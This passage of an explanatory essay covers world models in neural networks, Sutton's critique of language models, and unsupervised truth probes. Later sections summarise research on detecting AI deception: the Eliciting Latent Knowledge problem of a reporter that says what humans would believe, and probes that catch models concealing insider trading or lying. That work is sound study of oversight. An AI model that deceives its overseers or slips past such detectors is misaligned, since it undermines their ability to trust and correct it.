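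They also found what they call a goal compass, which registers the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations, so the map alone does not explain how the taxi found its way.

The journeys looked so bad because the network has to represent 4,516 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, using directions that overlap. Usually the signal for the true position is strong enough that the overlap doesn't matter. But the signal weakens late in a long journey when the destination is still far off, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal at some other intersection but not at this one. Training journeys started a median of 9 moves from their destination, while the journeys behind Vafa and colleagues' map started 32 moves away. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal or removed the interference from overlapping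 directions, the network gave much less probability to illegal turns.

They also reinterpreted the compression score. For each of 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place, a probe read the correct intersection after both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, while the probe still found the right intersection 99.8 per cent of the time. The score therefore measures how hard the remaining journey is as well as whether the network recognises where it is.

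This is a strong reply to the claim that the random-walk network has an incoherent map. Vafa and colleagues inferred what was inside the network from its mistakes, which can go wrong just as inferring it from successes can. A person with a perfect street map can still get lost by misjudging where they are on it. But the practical finding still holds, because the network does make illegal turns when detours take it far from familiar conditions. The reply also has little bearing on the networks trained on shortest routes, which had done much worse.

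### Good orbits and wrong forces

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked what a network had learned by training it further on a new task. Their main example comes from astronomy. Kepler could describe the paths of the planets accurately, but it was Newton who explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. The force between a planet and the sun is

$$F = G\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

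where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter.

Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. It predicted later positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, showing it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. A network that had organised its predictions around Newton's law should have needed few examples to learn the forces, but this one predicted them poorly.

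Next they trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched the predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five left out distance. When they gave another learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

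The comparison favours that other learner, because a network that had seen only positions would have very little evidence of the planet's mass. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. Doubling the mass would double the force on the planet but also make it twice as hard to move, so the orbit would stay nearly the same. The network therefore couldn't have given the right force even if it had worked out how gravity depends on distance. The strange formulas are also weak evidence of strange laws inside the network, since a program that must find a formula for inaccurate numbers may well find a different one for each sample.

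These objections explain some of the errors but not all. The positions show how a planet speeds up as it approaches the sun, so a network that used Newton's law should at least have made the force depend on distance in a consistent way. Vafa and colleagues also gave the network 100 other small tasks based on masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different solar systems and different answers for similar ones. These results are good evidence that predicting orbits accurately did not make Newton's quantities easy for the network to learn, but not that it contains five laws of gravity.

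### Grouping places by what comes next

Vafa and colleagues used Othello to investigate what these networks use to learn new tasks, if not the experimenters' quantities. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and tested them on other games. A network that learns in terms of boards should give the same answer for two games that have reached the same board. A transformer pretrained on Othello did so 70 per cent of the time, and one without that pretraining did so 71 per cent. The pretrained transformer was also worse at giving different answers for different boards.

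This is compatible with the edits to Othello-GPT, which showed a network using the board to choose its moves, because a network can do that and still rely on something simpler when it learns a new task. When Vafa and colleagues trained one network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the mistaken board allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. Their networks were also more likely to give the same answer for two boards that allowed the same moves than for two that didn't.

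Beckmann and colleagues found the same tendency in the taxi network. They sorted its intersections into 104 groups by which turns were legal there. For 91 per cent of intersections, the network's direction for the intersection was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. This makes some mistakes harmless, because if the network confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, its next turn will still be legal.

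Training on the next move encourages a network to group places in this way. Similarly, the robot didn't need to tell the two lifts apart to plan for average energy. "North and east are open here" is also closer to the agent's own terms than a street address is. A probe can read the address of almost every corner from the taxi network, but the network's internal representations of two corners miles apart may be more alike than those of two corners on the same block.

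## Language models learn the public description first, 2021–2026

A language model trained only on text can produce the sentence "The wall is two metres away" and calculate how much cable would reach the wall, but it has never approached one. The robot facing the wall has a count of steps but no word for metres. People wrote the model's training data for each other, so the data are full of the shared terms that a robot would have to develop from its own sensations.

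A language model also has a stream, which is text during pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and training makes the token that follows in the text more probable in similar contexts. A subjective description of what the model has learned would therefore be a list of statements like "After 'The cat is on the', the next token is 'mat' 30 per cent of the time".

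An observer could read a language model's prediction as a claim about text, about what people say, or about the world, and the three can differ. For example, 60 per cent of texts containing the words "Swallowed chewing gum stays in your stomach for" might continue with "seven years", mostly because articles repeat the myth to correct it, while 20 per cent of people in a survey might say they believe it. Swallowed gum normally passes through the body within days. A model that predicts text well gives "seven years" a probability of 0.6, matching how often the phrase follows in the texts.

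| What we take the 0.6 to be about | Correct value |
|---|---|
| How texts continue | 0.6 |
| How many people would say so if asked | 0.2 |
| Whether gum stays in the stomach for seven years | 0 |

The correct prediction also depends on the preceding text. If the sentence appears in a medical textbook, the probability of "seven years" might be only 0.05. Both 0.05 and 0.6 are accurate predictions about different kinds of text, so the difference does not come from a change in what the model has learned about stomachs.

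### What people would say and what will happen

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), Sutton made this difference his main objection to language models. He said they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In his view, they imitate people who have a model of the world, which is different from having one themselves. He also said they have no goal and, in normal use, get no feedback on whether they said the right thing.

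Patel replied that a model will predict a user's response if asked. Sutton answered that this isn't a prediction in any substantial sense, because the model won't be surprised if the user says something else, and won't change as a result.

Sutton is partly wrong, because a language model can assign probabilities to the user's words as well as its own. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, and the user says "no". The surprise, measured as $-\log_2 p$, is 3.3 bits, compared with 0.15 bits for "yes". The word "no" then becomes part of the model's input and affects everything it predicts next. But Sutton is right that in ordinary use the surprise doesn't change the network's weights, so the model will make the same prediction in the next conversation.

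A system trained to predict records can also learn about what produced them. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, yet it used information about the board to choose legal ones. Similarly, a model that predicts the next line of a weather station's log has to predict temperatures, regardless of what anyone would say about them. It might do so without learning anything deeper about the weather, like the network that predicted orbits but not forces.

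*Sutton's View* (2025), a blog post, raises a harder case. A language model asked what happens when someone touches a boiling pot will answer that they will probably burn their skin. This correctly predicts what will happen, even though the model learned it from what people say. People have written so much about burns that what they say matches what happens, just as steps and metres coincide on bare floor. The two are more likely to differ where people are commonly mistaken or have written nothing, for example about how far a particular robot rolls on a particular carpet.

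Sutton's objection is also hard to reconcile with his view, which he repeated to Patel, that an agent's knowledge is about its stream and can be tested against it. A language model in pre-training tests its predictions against its stream at every token, and for that model the next token is what happens next. The complaint that it has learned about text instead of the world depends on there being a world beyond the stream. Sutton's best answer is that the training text isn't the stream the model will have once people start using it, when it has to act and nobody supplies the correct next token.

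### Sutton's position in 2026

Sutton has since been more generous about language models, though he still holds his objection. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimated that fluent use of language is 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence. His remaining complaint was that their weights never change after release. Javed, his former student, mentioned two partial exceptions, both coding models that the software company Cursor updates with batches of data from many users. He thought this was an inefficient way for someone to teach a model something specific to their own work.

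At MIT in May 2026, Sutton said language models are both an example and a counterexample of his "bitter lesson", the claim that methods that scale with computing power eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge. The models use enormous amounts of computation, but they also depend on what people have written. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he proposed an alternative called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An OaK agent would turn features of its experience into problems to solve, learn an option for each problem, and learn what each option leads to. Sutton admitted he couldn't show a large-scale example, mainly because networks still can't reliably keep learning without losing earlier knowledge or the ability to learn.

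He also objects to calling any neural network a "model". In July 2026 he reserved the word for something that predicts the consequences of actions, including large ones, such as whether taking a job would make him happy (Hu Hanyan, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, 2026). That month he and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn while they run. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes his view that intelligence is "created and maintained from run-time experience".

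### Borrowed words, pictures and tests

One reply to Sutton is that a word can refer to something its user has never met. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still meant elm because others in his community could tell them apart. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference in a similar way, since the words in their training text are connected to things by their history.

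If a language model inherits the reference of the words it learns, "cat" in its sentences can refer to cats even though the model has never seen one. This doesn't show that the model knows anything about cats. A photocopy of a railway timetable also refers to real stations, though the photocopier knows nothing about trains. Inherited reference determines what would make a sentence true, but not whether the system that produced the sentence can find out if it is true.

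Training on images gives a model information beyond what people chose to write, because a photograph depends on what was in front of the camera. A model that connects "cat" with photographs of cats therefore meets much of Harnad's demand that symbols be grounded in perception. But people still chose what to photograph and how to describe it, and the photographs don't show the model what would have happened if it had moved the camera.

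Training on the results of actions is a better answer to Sutton. Suppose a language model writes a program, runs it, and receives 1 if it passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. The model's estimate of its chance of passing is a forecast in the same sense used for robots. The option is to write and run the program, and the termination value is the test result. Nobody has to have written down what the program would do. The test result is a consequence of the model's own action, and training can use it to correct the model.

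Sutton accepts much of this. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports on a 2026 talk in which he criticized systems that don't evaluate their own output when they run. He listed the programming agent Claude Code and the mathematical system AlphaProof among the systems capable of true discovery, because program runs and formal proofs can show which attempts work. The objection that language models have no goal and no ground truth therefore applies much more to a text predictor by itself than to the agents built from one.

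Patel suggested that pre-training could give an agent reasonable first guesses, which it would then improve by experience. Sutton replied that there can be no first guess without a truth for it to be a guess about. But an agent with tests has such a truth, so by Sutton's own standard, what it learned from text can serve as a starting point. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, but that people who favour one tend to neglect the other.

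Even when an agent can act, an observer can read too much into its forecasts. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs. Eighty work and pass their tests, ten fail, and ten pass although they are faulty. An agent that forecasts the test results perfectly will expect 90 programs to pass. An observer who takes this as a forecast of which programs work will be wrong about ten of them. Tests are also easier to find for programs and proofs than for most other things people want to know.

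### Looking for truth without labels

Since language models can output common misconceptions, some researchers have looked inside them for a more reliable answer. An ordinary probe for truth needs statements labelled true or false, which is a problem if the model might know something the people labelling them don't. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that finds a probe without such labels.

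The method starts with a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It records the network's activations for both versions, then subtracts the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". This removes most of the uninteresting difference that the two versions end in different words. A probe then turns each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the statement is true. Call these numbers $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

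$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2 + \left[\min(p^+,p^-)\right]^2$$

The first term is small if the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to every statement.

| $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
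| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show that reversing every answer leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever direction gave the higher accuracy, though they also described a way to choose without labels.

On ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, averaged over five models. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they didn't favour one label, were right 67.2 per cent of the time. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent, so the activations contained much information that the label-free method missed.

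Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. UnifiedQA may have known correct answers that it did not give, but it may also simply have been confused by the unusual input, since they noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on it. They had not tested the method on a model that was actively lying.

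### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The method assumes that few features other than truth reverse when "Yes" becomes "No". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss does not enforce this. The last two rows of the table both have a loss of zero, and a probe may use either row for any question. It could answer "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "No" to the rest, and its loss would still be zero.

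This proves that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Burns's method uses a simple linear probe, which may be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They compared contrast-consistent search with two standard methods that ignore consistency. One finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and the other sorts the activations into two clusters.

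In the first experiment, the methods had to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. All of them did well until the experimenters added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews then fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The two standard methods and many of the contrast-consistent probes had learned to detect which word had been added. The probes differed from one another only in their random starting values.

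Because real data seldom contain anything so artificial, the next experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies and stated, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, and the review itself had little effect on their predictions. An instruction-tuned version of another model showed an equally clear effect only when Alice expressed her opinion repeatedly and emphatically.

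Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that concluding the probes had found a representation of what Alice believes might also be over-reading. Each prompt contained Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", followed by the word the method added. A feature that registered only whether the two words matched would explain the results equally well, without representing anybody's beliefs.

Another of their experiments is less open to this explanation. The prompt showed Alice naming the topics of texts correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The model then had to name the topic of a final text, on which Alice gave no opinion. When that text was about a company, almost half the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. The two standard methods mostly predicted the correct topic, so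 this is evidence only that the problem can occur.

The probes' performance also depended on wording that should not have affected what the model knew. On questions about common misconceptions, they did better when the prompt asked for literal answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search and the method that ignores consistency usually agreed. The original success apparently depended little on the consistency of truth and came mostly from comparing "Yes" with "No" on questions where truth happened to be the most prominent remaining difference.

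A later method reduced the distractions by grouping similar activations and adjusting each group separately. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) acknowledges that this doesn't separate what a model knows from the beliefs of a character it is simulating. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more rules of logic wouldn't necessarily help.

### The diamond and the camera

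Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show after each possible action. Its owners want to know whether the diamond is really there, so they train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions using the internal activity of the part that makes the predictions. They train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

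A reporter that answers according to what the system knows about the diamond would do just as well as one that works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and says that.

| Situation | Diamond is there | Reporter of the facts | Reporter of human belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, in training | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Obvious theft, in training | No | "No" | "No" |
| Thief puts a picture in front of the camera | No | "No" | "Yes" |

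Adding the last case to the training data wouldn't fix this, because the owners would be fooled too and would label it "Yes". They could stage a theft and label it correctly, but a reporter of human belief might then learn to allow for that trick and still be fooled by a subtler one. The probe trained only on bare floor has the same problem, except that here there may be no equivalent of the tape measure for checking the cases that matter.

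It is unclear which reporter training would produce. The factual reporter might be simpler, because it doesn't need to simulate a person. But it has to translate the system's own terms into human ones, and the two sets of terms could differ much more than "mine" and "yours" differ from black and white. Christiano and his co-authors wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. Burns and colleagues took a reasonable, empirical approach and tried to make progress on existing models. However, a method that works on today's questions may have found only the reporter of human belief.

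### Probes for lies in 2025

Much of the later work again trains probes on labelled examples and tests how far they generalise. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them on more realistic ones, such as a model concealing insider trading. Their probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses at a threshold that falsely flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, but they thought this was not good enough for a robust defence.

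Arithmetic supports their caution. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones, so fewer than one in eleven flagged responses will be deceptive.

*Liars' Bench* (2025) tested lie detectors, including probes, on more than 70,000 lies and honest responses from four models. The detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially where the conversation alone didn't reveal that the model had lied. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued that there is a more basic problem: we don't yet have enough examples to test a detector on, because we need to know that the model in each one was deceiving someone, and not just mistaken or playing a role. A list of true and false statements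 can't replace these examples, because it records what people know rather than what the model knows.

### When a model says "I"

The subjective descriptions that Ring and Sutton wanted have to be about the agent's own inputs, outputs and time steps. Language models also make claims about themselves, which can sound like subjective descriptions without meeting this requirement. For example, a text-only model that writes "I get tired after a long walk" is describing someone else's kind of experience. "After this sentence, 'mat' comes next 30 per cent of the time" is a subjective description of the model's stream, even though it doesn't contain the word "I".

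Suppose engineers connect a language model to the robot, and the model outputs "I will reach the wall in 20 steps". The sentence may come from the manual, or it may depend on the robot's forecast. To find out, a technician could fit the larger wheels and wait for the robot's forecast to fall to 10. If the model still outputs 20 when the forecast is its only information about the change, its first-person sentence came from the manual.

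Felix Binder and colleagues ran a related test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained language models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether their answer to a question would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on records of how the first one actually behaved. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, though the two should have done equally well if the first had learned about itself only from such records. When further training changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

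These predictions are subjective descriptions as defined here, because they state what the model would output given an input, and anyone can check them by giving it that input. However, the models showed the advantage only on simple tasks and failed on more complex ones. A model could also succeed by working out its answer internally and then describing it, which requires access to its own computation but no general understanding of itself.

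Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald got a different result in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 models about grammar and which words were likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. So the answers could be accurate without the model having any special access to itself. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they had not trained the models to predict themselves, which may explain some of the difference.

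Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed models' internal states directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activations a model produced for a concept, added the pattern while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In some of these cases it reported an injected thought before it had written anything it could have inferred one from.

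This is better evidence than a fluent first-person sentence, because the experimenter knows what caused the report. But the experiment tested only whether the model noticed the concept and named it correctly, so it doesn't justify trusting other details the model adds, such as how the thought feels.
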